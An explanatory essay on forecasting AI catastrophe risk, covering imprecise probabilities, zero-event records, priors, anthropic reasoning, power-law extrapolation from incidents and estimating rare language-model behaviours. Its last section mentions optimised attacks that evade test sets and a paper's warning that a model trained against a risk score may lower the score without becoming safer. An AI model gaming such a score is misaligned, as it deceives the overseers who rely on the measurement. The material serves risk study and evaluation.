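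Part of the fault lies in the inputs, since each doctor gave the other's main diagnosis no chance. Bayes' theorem would give the same result from the same figures. If each doctor had allowed just 0.1% for the other's diagnosis, the tumour's probability would drop to about 5%. Daniel, a computer scientist in Prague, stresses that Dempster's rule assumes independent and reliable sources, and two doctors who contradict each other this sharply can't both be reliable. A rule that assumes only that at least one of them is right gives the tumour a plausibility of about 0.02. But *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* argues that the rule itself is at fault because it cannot manage conflict between sources.

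Lohn cites Zadeh's *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986) on such paradoxes and accepts that the variety of rules and results is an important shortcoming. This is awkward for AI risk, where conflict between experts is the main reason for wanting a new method.

### Intervals, sets and possibilities

A forecaster can also admit ignorance by giving a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator who says that an AI model has a 25% to 50% chance of producing inaccurate information, instead of giving a single figure of 40%. To make the range easier to grasp, the paper compares its lower end to the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses and its upper end to the chance of getting one head in one toss.

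A *credal set* extends this idea to whole probability distributions. It contains every distribution that the forecaster considers reasonable, and the forecaster learns by applying Bayes' theorem to each one separately. Suppose Forecaster B will say only that the chance of a flaw is between 1% and 50%. The chance of an accident next month is then between 0.2% and 10%. After five clean months, the range is 0.07% to 4.9%. After a single accident, both ends are 20%.

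A starting range that is too wide makes this kind of learning impossible. If B allows every value from 0% to 100% for the chance of a flaw, the forecast for next month is "between 0% and 20%". It stays there after any number of clean months, because some starting value is always close enough to 100% to outweigh the clean record. To learn from that record, B must rule out the values closest to 100% before seeing any evidence, which takes the sort of judgment the range was supposed to make unnecessary.

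*Possibility theory* gives each outcome a possibility between 0 and 1, according to how compatible it is with the evidence. These numbers need not add up to 1, and the possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the possibilities of A and B. Lawson (2026), in *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps*, applies this to storm forecasts and measures ignorance as 1 minus the highest possibility. In one example with six risk categories, "enhanced" has the highest possibility, 0.6, so the ignorance is 0.4. To convert the forecast to probabilities, Lawson puts that 0.4 in a separate "unsure" bin and divides the other 0.6 among the categories in proportion to their possibilities. This gives "enhanced" a probability of 0.267, compared with 0.444 without the bin.

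Lawson also proposes a five-number scorecard for such forecasts once the outcome is known. It measures how much possibility the forecast gave the actual outcome relative to its top choice, how spread out the forecast was, how far the outcome's share exceeded the average category's, how much ignorance the forecaster admitted, and how clearly the outcome led its nearest rival. If the storm risk in the example turns out to be "enhanced", the scores are 1, 0.375, 0.625, 0.4 and 0.33, in that order. Lawson demonstrates the scorecard on made-up forecasts, so its value in practice is unknown.

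Few risk managers use any of these methods. Kutej and Rass began their review with about 370 publications and found that probability still dominates the field, although they consider fuzzy and evidence-based methods particularly suitable for epistemic uncertainty. They also distinguish a deeper kind of ignorance, in which an analyst can't meaningfully specify even a plausible range.

### Grading an imprecise forecast

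Forecasters who give single probabilities can be judged with a proper scoring rule, which gives them their best expected score when they report what they really think. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011) proved in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* that no similar rule exists for intervals.

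A generous version of the Brier score grades an interval by whichever end is closer to the outcome. Under this rule, a forecast of "between 0 and 1" always gets a perfect score, so forecasters have an incentive to claim total ignorance. Adding the interval's width as a penalty creates the opposite problem, since a forecaster who honestly holds an interval can do better by feigning precision. Whatever the outcome, the interval from 0.25 to 0.75 gets a penalty of 1/16 + 1/2, or 9/16, while a forecast of 0.5 gets 1/4.

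No scoring rule can encourage honest reporting of both intervals and single probabilities. A forecast of a yes-or-no event has two possible penalties, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't. Plotting these penalties against each other for all single probabilities from 0 to 1 gives a continuous curve. If an interval's pair of penalties lies on or above the curve, some single probability does at least as well in either case, so forecasters have no reason to report the interval. If the pair lies below the curve, the interval beats some single probability in both cases, so a forecaster who believes that probability does better by reporting the interval.

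Lawson's conversion creates the same incentive. The "unsure" bin never comes true, so any probability a forecaster puts there earns no credit. The logarithmic score penalises forecasters more the less probability they gave to what happened. Under this score, putting 0.4 in the "unsure" bin worsens the result by 0.74 bits whichever category occurs, unless the forecast had already given that category zero probability. Lawson uses several scores together, but a forecaster graded on this one alone would do best never to admit ignorance.

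In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue against combining two popular views: that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy, and that rational beliefs can be imprecise.

Seidenfeld and colleagues found a partial solution by grading the lower end of the interval first and using the upper end only to break ties. This rewards honesty from forecasters who judge each possible report by its worst expected score. However, each forecast then gets two scores, and adding them together brings the original problem back.

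Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, keep an ordinary scoring rule and ask forecasters which single probabilities they would be willing to report under it. The result depends on how the forecasters make decisions. If they accept any report that is best according to at least one probability in their set, their answers reproduce the set exactly. If they instead choose the report whose worst expected score is best, they give only one number. Under the Brier score, that number is 50% if their range includes it, and otherwise the end of the range nearest to 50%. Such a forecaster with a range of 3% to 32% would answer 32%.

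Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, have the person who will use the forecast announce several ways of averaging over the forecaster's set of probabilities, with a chance of using each. The user picks one at random after receiving the report, and the forecaster gets a share of whatever the user gains by acting on the result. If the user had announced a single method, the forecaster could have reported just the one probability it would produce. Because the method is random, reporting the whole set is the best strategy, provided that the user always has a unique best action. The scheme needs decisions whose results arrive while both people are alive to share the gain, which limits its use for forecasts of extinction.

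### Whether a choice needs one number

Bayesians, who represent all uncertainty with probabilities, can reply that the two-level forecast already does what Lohn wants. Forecasters A and B both said 2%, but their distributions over θ showed how differently they would react to new evidence. Lohn answers that a distribution imposes a structure that is rarely justified, such as a bell curve. This complaint is fair, but it also applies to the alternatives. An expert who can't defend a distribution will also struggle to explain why ignorance is 0.996 and not 0.9, or why an interval ends exactly where it does. Lohn concedes that belief and plausibility are, like probability, attempts to "quantify the unknowable".

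Bayesians also object that people eventually have to act. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and would prevent an accident that costs $100 million. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of the accident is above 20%. A range of 3% to 32%, like the one from Yager's rule, includes values on both sides of that threshold. In Singh and colleagues' terms, buying and not buying are then incomparable, because neither is better for every probability in the set. A decision maker who plans for the worst will buy the safeguard, and one who takes the midpoint of 17.5% won't. Singh and colleagues note that averaging with fixed weights amounts to acting on one precise belief, so the second decision maker could have stated 17.5% from the start.

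Planning for the worst is different, and Bayesians think it is a mistake. Suppose one ticket pays $100 if the accident happens and another pays $100 if it doesn't. With the same range, a worst-case planner would pay at most $3 for the first ticket and $68 for the second. If offered the tickets separately for $15 and $80, the planner would refuse both, although together they cost $95 and are certain to pay $100. A defender can answer that few real decisions come in such pairs, and that the range at least shows that the evidence hasn't settled whether to buy the safeguard.

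Lohn's advice to policymakers doesn't depend on which side of this argument is right. They should keep asking experts for probabilities, but should also ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Nobody knows whether the answers would be more accurate than probabilities. Lohn suspects they could be worse, because analysts have had less practice with them, or better, if an expert's reliability is easier to judge than whether the expert is right.

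## What a record without catastrophes can show

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and no AI catastrophe has happened in the four years since. How much this record should lower a forecast depends on how high the risk could have been without causing a catastrophe in that time.

### The highest risk that fits the record

Suppose a catastrophe has the same chance, p, in every year, and the years are independent. The probability of n clean years in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject a value of p if it would make the clean run a piece of luck with a probability below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the highest value that survives:

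p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For four years this comes to 53%. If the yearly chance were that high, four years would still pass without a catastrophe one time in twenty. The figure is not a forecast, and it doesn't mean that p has a 95% chance of being lower. A yearly chance of 50% would produce the same clean record one time in sixteen, so four years don't rule that out either.

When n is large, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it only for samples above 30, and for four years it would give 75% instead of the exact 53%. By the same rule, the record alone would need to cover about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to support a bound of 0.1% on the yearly chance.

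Small samples can rule out large risks. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients at early doses. If seven patients take a protective treatment with cisplatin and none loses hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 230 such patients.

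An upper bound can mislead when used in a further calculation. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes Smith's newborn daughter, who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000. Using the rule of three's upper bound of 3/13,000 as the chance of a false positive gave her less than a 2% chance of being ill. The paper's own estimate of 1 in 14,000 gave 5.3%. The upper bound was meant to be cautious, but it made illness look less likely. A company that monitors its AI agents could make the same mistake if it used such a bound to judge its first alarm.

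A clean record is also only as reliable as the search for harm. Nobody would overlook the death of a tenth of humanity, but investigators might never discover that AI had contributed to a smaller disaster.

### How the prior sets the answer

Forecasting from the record also requires a prior, meaning a distribution over *p* from before the record began. A common choice is the beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, which works as if the forecaster had already seen *a* years with a catastrophe and *b* years without one. After *n* more years without a catastrophe, the predictive probability of one in the next year is *a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

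The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which makes a and b both 1. After four clean years, Laplace's rule gives 1/6. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for someone with no information, sets both to one half and gives 1/10. *Laplace's rule of succession in information geometry* (2015) calls these the "add-one" and "add-one-half" rules. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane gave half the probability to the event never happening and spread the other half evenly over p from 0 to 1, as Laplace did. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) explains that the probability of the event then falls with the square of the length of the record, and after four clean years it is 1/36.

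| Prior | First year | After 4 clean years | After 100 clean years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace: every chance equally likely | 50% | 16.7% | 0.98% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 10% | 0.50% |
| Haldane: half "never", half Laplace | 25% | 2.8% | 0.01% |
| As if one catastrophe in 1,000 earlier years | 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.09% |

After the same four years, the highest forecast in the table is about 170 times the lowest. The forecast in the last row hardly changes because four years add little to a prior belief equivalent to a thousand years of evidence.

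*Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) examines why Laplace's and Jeffreys's priors give different answers if both express ignorance. Winkler and colleagues conclude that neither prior is uninformative when no events have occurred. Both put half their probability on values of p above 50%, which hardly anyone would believe about a rare danger. The 1/6 from Laplace's rule therefore mostly reflects a starting assumption of 1/2, and it would be a mistake to quote it as what four years of experience have taught us about AI.

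### The same limit in software testing

Aircraft regulators ask for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how long engineers would have to watch a system before they could believe such a figure. If the engineers start with no view about the failure rate, then after t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further t hours without one is

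t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The system therefore has even odds of running without failure for as long again as it already has. To get even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the engineers would first have to observe a billion, which is about 114,000 years. If they need even odds of a million hours but can test for only a thousand, they essentially have to believe before testing that the system has those odds.

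Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a first failure, but not enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for a first failure is more than a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also examined statistical models of how software improves as programmers remove bugs. For one program, the model predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and that the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

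The sceptics' 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly over the 77 years from 2023, is about two in a billion per hour. Supporting that figure from the record alone would take roughly 190,000 years without a catastrophe. The worried group's 20% chance is about 0.29% a year, and rejecting it would take about a thousand years without one. Four years without a catastrophe had a probability of 98.8% at the worried group's rate and 99.99% at the sceptics', so they should shift the odds between the two groups by only about 1%. The sceptics may still be right, but they need other evidence to justify their confidence.

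Conservative Bayesian inference is a partial remedy. Safety assessors often can't defend a whole prior, but they may be able to defend one or two statements about it, such as 50% confidence that a piece of software has no dangerous fault. The method gives the least favourable result across all priors that fit those statements. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reviews the method, and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) uses it to find the worst-case probability that software will run without failure in the future.

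Suppose a forecaster is 50% confident that AI cannot cause a catastrophe and has no view about the yearly chance if it can. After four years without a catastrophe, the highest forecast for the next year that fits these beliefs is 6%. The forecaster would reach it by putting the other 50% on a yearly chance of about 25%. A much higher chance would probably have produced a catastrophe already, and a much lower one would add less to next year's risk.

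The result depends heavily on the 50% confidence that a catastrophe is impossible. If that confidence is only 10%, the worst case is 22%, and if it is zero, the worst case has no limit below 100%. The forecaster therefore still has to justify a strong belief, although a simpler one than a full prior.

The calculation also assumes that the years are independent once the yearly chance is known. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) deals with cases where this may be false. In an extreme case, one clean year would guarantee that the next three were clean too. The four years would then provide only one year's worth of evidence, and the 6% would rise to 17%.

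Safety regulators have mostly worked around the problem. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed higher reliability had to add separate safety mechanisms. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability by statistical testing.

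### Why four years of AI may count for less

The bounds so far assume that the four years are exchangeable with one another and with the next year. Littlewood and Strigini warn against this assumption even for ordinary software. A program that is reliable for one group of users may fail often for another, and fixing one fault can introduce a worse one. After a fix, engineers need a new period without failures before they can be confident that it did no harm. The problem is greater for AI, because the models and their uses keep changing.

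Growing use alone can remove most of the reassurance. Suppose AI use doubles every year while the risk per use stays the same. If the first year counts as one unit of exposure, the four years without a catastrophe contain 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units, and the fifth year will contain 16. The 95% upper bound on the chance of a catastrophe in the fifth year is then 1 − 0.05^(16/15), or 96%, compared with 53% if use had stayed constant.

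New abilities reduce n, the number of comparable years. Suppose that only an AI system able to work unsupervised for days could cause a certain catastrophe, and that such systems have existed for one year. The three earlier years are then irrelevant, so n is 1 and the bound is 95%. If only the systems of the last three months are comparable, n is 0.25, and even a yearly chance of 99.99% would fit the record. A forecaster could compromise by giving each year half the weight of the one after it. The four years would then count as 1.875 years, and the bound would be 80%.

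Better safeguards weaken the record too, so forecasters who believe that the newest systems are much safer need evidence about the safeguards themselves.

### Choosing a reference class

When a system's own record is short, a forecaster can use the longer record of a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to provide a frequency. Winkler and colleagues give a medical example where this works well. Radiologists had long used a contrast agent that caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent had caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three allows a risk of up to 1.8% for the new agent, 12 times the old agent's risk. Winkler and colleagues instead used a prior with the old agent's risk as its average and a 95% chance that the new risk was less than five times as high. This gave the next patient a 0.022% chance of a serious reaction.

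This is reasonable because the two agents do the same job in the same kind of patient. For AI, people disagree about the right comparison. One option is earlier technologies. If a forecaster counts 100 important inventions, none of which wiped out humanity, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 102 chance of doing so. If only nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens seem dangerous enough to compare, n is 2 and the chance is 1 in 4. These figures are per technology, not per year.

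Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) concluded in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* that, because *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers this upper bound to 1 in 870,000. For other animals, *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* gives a background rate of two extinctions per 10,000 species per century, but about 543 vertebrate species have disappeared since 1900.

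| Reference class | Record | Yearly chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Genus *Homo*, natural causes | None in 2 million years | Below 1 in 870,000 |
| Vertebrate species, background rate | 2 per 10,000 species per century | 1 in 500,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, natural causes | None in 200,000 years | Below 1 in 87,000 |
| Vertebrate species since 1900 | About 543 lost, against 29,400 evaluated | About 1 in 6,500 |
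| Humans since ChatGPT, by Laplace's rule | None in 4 years | 1 in 6 |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say their bound offers no guarantee about dangers our ancestors never faced, so it does not cover AI. A forecaster who expects advanced AI to treat humans roughly as humans have treated other animals would naturally choose the vertebrates lost since 1900 as a comparison, while one who sees AI as one more tool would choose earlier inventions. By choosing either comparison, the forecaster settles much of the argument about AI before calculating anything.

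Industrial accidents are a third option, with the advantage that many have happened. Very few come near the scale of a catastrophe, so the forecaster has to extrapolate from smaller events, which is the subject of the next section. Long records of good service can also end abruptly. Littlewood and Strigini mention the American Bell system's telephone switches, which reportedly had no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

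Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Nor does anyone have one for how similar AI is to its possible reference classes. Some critics conclude that forecasts based on these classes have no place in policy, an objection covered in the later discussion of decisions. A more modest response is to calculate the forecast with several reference classes and report how much it changes.

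### The survivor problem

If AI had killed everyone in 2024, nobody would be counting clean years now. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of disasters that would prevent observers from existing. ("Anthropic" here means "relating to human observers" and has nothing to do with the company.)

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) illustrates the effect with a supervolcano. Suppose an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in some period, and humanity would have a 10% chance of surviving it. In half of all possible worlds there is no eruption, and in another 5% humanity survives one. Among the worlds where humanity still exists, only one in eleven (0.05 / 0.55) has had an eruption. The true chance is 5.5 times as high, and this factor grows without limit as the chance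 of survival approaches zero.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, also argue that the Earth's long survival can't show that doomsday events are rare. They instead use the ages of planets and the Earth's relatively late formation to estimate that the rate of such events from outside causes is below one per billion years.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the 5.5 but denies that people should multiply their estimates by it. The calculation starts from a known chance of eruption and works out what survivors will see. Forecasters have to reason in the other direction, from what they see to an unknown chance. Let p be the chance of an eruption in each period and q the chance of surviving one. The probability of a particular history with k eruptions in n periods, all of them survived, is

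pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × qᵏ

The factor qᵏ is the same for every value of p, so it cancels out of Bayes' theorem, leaving the ordinary formula for estimating a coin's bias from n tosses. High eruption rates leave survivors with misleadingly quiet histories, but they also leave very few survivors, and the two effects cancel.

Survivors could not have seen humanity die out, but a Martian watching the Earth from safety could have. Thomas argues that the Martian and a human should still reach the same estimate of the risk, because they know the same facts about the Earth's history.

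*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* makes a similar case about the Cold War. Suppose that a 99% risk of extinction and a 10% risk were equally likely beforehand. Survival then favours the lower risk by 90 to 1. This result holds under both main theories about how to reason from one's own existence, including the one that gives extra weight to worlds with more people.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take the anthropic shadow more seriously but find that it makes little difference to their bound. If intelligence able to study its own past arises through a single chance step, the bias can at most roughly double the bound. The record becomes worthless only if that step always takes a fixed time close to 200,000 years, which they consider implausible. Thomas objects even to the rough doubling because it leaves out part of the evidence that survival provides.

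Thomas's argument seems stronger, but it relies on the principle that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many observers there will be. Thomas expects this principle to be controversial.

Most of the AI events that forecasters ask about would leave people alive to record them, so they would not create a survivor problem. This is true of a cyberattack that did $100 billion of damage, a loss of control in which people survived, and even a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity. The problem could affect forecasts of extinction, or of a collapse so complete that nobody was left to study the past. Someone who accepts the argument should ignore the four years without a catastrophe when forecasting those events. But at the worried group's rate, those years moved the odds by only about 1%, so ignoring them would change an AI forecast very little.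 The dispute matters far more for asteroids and volcanoes, where the record covers hundreds of thousands of years.

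## Extrapolating from smaller and more frequent events

A record with no AI catastrophes still contains many smaller accidents. If these have the same causes as the rare disaster, forecasters can use their frequency to estimate how often the disaster should happen. Insurers do this with financial losses and nuclear regulators with faults that could have become accidents. AI companies have begun to do it with the behaviour of their models.

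### From many small losses to one large one

*Dark Speculation* (2025) borrows a simple model of AI harm from insurance, the compound Poisson process, in which harmful events arrive at some average rate and each has a random size. To use such a model for catastrophes, a forecaster has to know how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. One common assumption is a power law:

N(above x) = N(above u) × (x / u)^−a

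N(above x) is the number of incidents a year that do more damage than x. The threshold u is low enough that many incidents exceed it, and the tail exponent a sets how fast N falls as x increases. If a = 1, a tenth as many incidents exceed 10x as exceed x.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 AI incidents a year each cause more than $10 million in damage. A $100 billion disaster is 10,000 times as large, so if damage follows a power law with tail exponent a, disasters above that size occur at a rate of 20 × 10,000^−a per year.

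| Tail exponent a | A tenfold larger incident is rarer by | Yearly rate above $100 billion | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times | 0.03 | 32 years |
| 1 | 10 times | 0.002 | 500 years |
| 1.3 | 20 times | 0.0001 | 7,900 years |

The first rate is about 250 times the last, although all three exponents could look reasonable on a graph of small incidents. The standard error of the usual estimate of a is roughly a divided by the square root of the number of incidents. If the true value of a is 1, an estimate from one year's 20 incidents would give a 95% range for the $100 billion rate of about 0.00004 to 0.1 a year. Ten years of incidents would narrow the range to between 0.0006 and 0.007 a year, but the early incidents would by then involve very old AI systems.

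Uncertainty about the exponent a also raises the forecast. A forecaster who considers the three exponents in the table equally likely should average their rates, which gives 0.011 per year. That is more than five times the rate at the middle exponent.

Another problem with low exponents is that the average of past losses will usually underestimate the long-run average. Nassim Taleb and Pasquale Cirillo have stressed this problem in their work on wars and pandemics. If a is 1 or less, the average loss in the formula is infinite. Real losses have a ceiling, so their average is finite, but it depends mostly on huge events that the record probably doesn't include. Even at a = 1.3, disasters above $100 billion would account for 6% of all losses in the long run, despite happening once in 7,900 years.

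### A fit to cyber losses

A recent attempt to fit such a tail comes from cyber insurance. Insurers worry about attacks and failures that hit many companies at once, but a recent list of those that caused at least $800 million in damage has only 24 entries for 30 years. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) added smaller events of the same type. A language model sorted insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events with at least two victims. Four of the 24 catastrophes happened in the same period, and all four ranked in the top ten by number of victims. The paper therefore used the number of victims, adjusted for how many claims each year contained, as a stand-in for damage.

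The fitted exponent was 0.74, so an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. The largest event by number of victims was the MOVEit breach, an attack on file-transfer software. The estimated average wait for an event 100 times that size, which Henderson and colleagues put at up to $200 billion, was 206 years.

That average wait of 206 years comes from refitting the curve to 10,000 random resamples of the data, and the waits varied widely, with a standard deviation of 621 years. Averaging waits also makes the danger look smaller than averaging rates would. If half the fits gave a wait of 20 years and half gave 400, the average wait would be 210 years, but the average rate would be 0.026 a year, or one event every 38 years. To get the predictive probability, a forecaster needs the average rate, which here must be higher than one in 206 a year.

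The shape of the curve is also uncertain. Henderson and colleagues compared the power law with two curves that make enormous events much rarer, a lognormal and a power law with a cutoff. Both fitted slightly better on average, but not decisively. The researchers kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case.

Henderson and colleagues' own check against history is less reassuring. The fit implies an event ten times the size of MOVEit every 28 years, but if MOVEit cost $1 billion, there have been nine such events in the past 28 years. They respond that most of the historical damage occurred before 2005, and that only one event since then has been ten times as large as the $1.7 billion CrowdStrike outage. The fit may therefore hold for recent years, but this also means that the pattern of cyber losses changed greatly within three decades, and the estimate of a 206-year wait depends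 on it not changing again.

### What AI incident records can support

AI insurers don't have enough claims to repeat this exercise. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that no systematic claims history exists for AI agents, and uses records of other losses only to check that its assumed severities are on a realistic scale. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) says that a model of AI catastrophes can be calibrated only by analogy with events such as cloud outages.

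Public databases contain more cases but little information about their size. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile largely from news reports, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates severity from 1 to 5 for ten types of harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats these ratings as a ranking only, because a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. The power-law formula requires the ratio x/u, which can't be calculated from a ranking.

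*RiskNet* (2026) grouped some 265,000 news reports into 54,386 AI incidents and found that the number of reports per incident followed a power law with an exponent of about 2.53. Report counts measure news coverage rather than harm, so a minor embarrassment at a famous company could rank above a fatal accident that received little coverage.

News coverage also distorts the count. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rise in reported incidents could mean that AI has become more dangerous per use, that people are using it more, or that journalists are paying more attention. Databases built from news favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English and miss slow or widespread harm, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

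Failing to record small incidents can make a catastrophe look more likely. In the earlier invented case with a = 1, 20 incidents a year exceed $10 million and 0.2 exceed $1 billion. If the news covers every incident above $1 billion but only half of all those above $10 million, the estimated exponent drops from 1 to 0.85, and the forecast for disasters above $100 billion doubles from 0.002 to 0.004 a year.

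It isn't clear what to count as one incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the 12 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations because a few entries summarised many cases. The researchers treat such counts as lower bounds on the true harm.

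The distribution may also be changing while analysts measure it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that incidents involving the most advanced AI roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew about 4.5-fold each year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% in two years. Over a similar period, the worst losses seem to have grown. In an early case, an airline chatbot invented a refund policy. A later lawsuit accused Google's AI search of making false claims that cost a solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk, and the report calls the usage data too noisy for strong conclusions.

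If both trends are real, the risk of catastrophe could rise even as incidents become less frequent. For example, if incidents above $10 million fell from 20 a year to 10 while the tail exponent *a* fell from 1 to 0.7, the rate of incidents above $100 billion would rise from 0.002 to 0.016 a year.

### Rare behaviour in AI models

AI companies have better data about their own models, because they can run a model as often as they can afford to. But a test may contain a thousand prompts, while a deployed model answers billions a day, so a failure too rare to appear in the test could still happen many times in use.

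Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn from tests in which nothing goes wrong. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so each prompt has some probability, p, of producing the unwanted behaviour, even if it usually doesn't. Researchers can estimate p for every test prompt and see how it rises among the most dangerous ones. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the scores of these prompts should follow a simple pattern:

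log(fraction of prompts with a score above ψ) = A × ψ + B, where ψ = −log(−log p)

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p for the worst prompt by the same factor. If p is 0.01% for the worst prompt in a hundred and 0.1% for the worst in a thousand, the factor is 0.75, and the line predicts a p of 0.56% for the worst in 10,000 and 2.1% for the worst in 100,000.

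A deployment can be risky even if each prompt is very unlikely to produce a bad output. If a million prompts each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of producing one, the chance of at least one bad output is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. They used between 100 and 1,000 test prompts to predict the worst result among up to 90,000. For the dangerous requests, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. These results support extrapolation by a factor of up to about 1,000, but going from a thousand prompts to a billion would require extrapolating by a factor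 of a million.

The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the real ones and include the most dangerous kinds. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows what happens when a dangerous kind is missing. In one experiment, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts would miss them 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 would include at least one 94% of the time. The test prompts can follow a perfectly straight line without revealing the attacks. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the highest risk of an offensive reply for all eleven models in the study.

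The paper proposes training models so that the forecast becomes accurate. In its two main experiments, this training cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60. The paper also warns that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

Other researchers estimate very small probabilities directly. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied tiny language models whose rare outputs had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They limited each estimate to about 65,000 runs of the model and used more than four billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities. The most successful approach was importance sampling, which tests inputs likely to produce the rare output more often and then gives each resulting rare output less weight to compensate. If a kind of input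 appears 1,000 times as often as it normally would, each rare output it produces counts as one thousandth of an occurrence.

Importance sampling works only if the search finds examples of the rare event. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for the rarest outputs it often finds none and returns an estimate of zero. They instead split the rare event into stages, each fairly likely once the previous one has happened. For example, five stages with a 10% chance each give a probability of one in 100,000. Their method did better than the strongest earlier method in many of their tests, but they also used small models. If underestimates were much worse than overestimates, an older method that tended to overestimate could do better.

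Newer work applies these ideas to larger systems. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the chance that a given prompt produces a harmful answer, which is the p that Jones and colleagues' method needs. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used the staged approach in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often models including GPT-5.4 produce extremely long answers, sometimes with as few as 200 test runs. They drew their prompts from an artificial distribution, so they caution against reading the results as rates in ordinary use.

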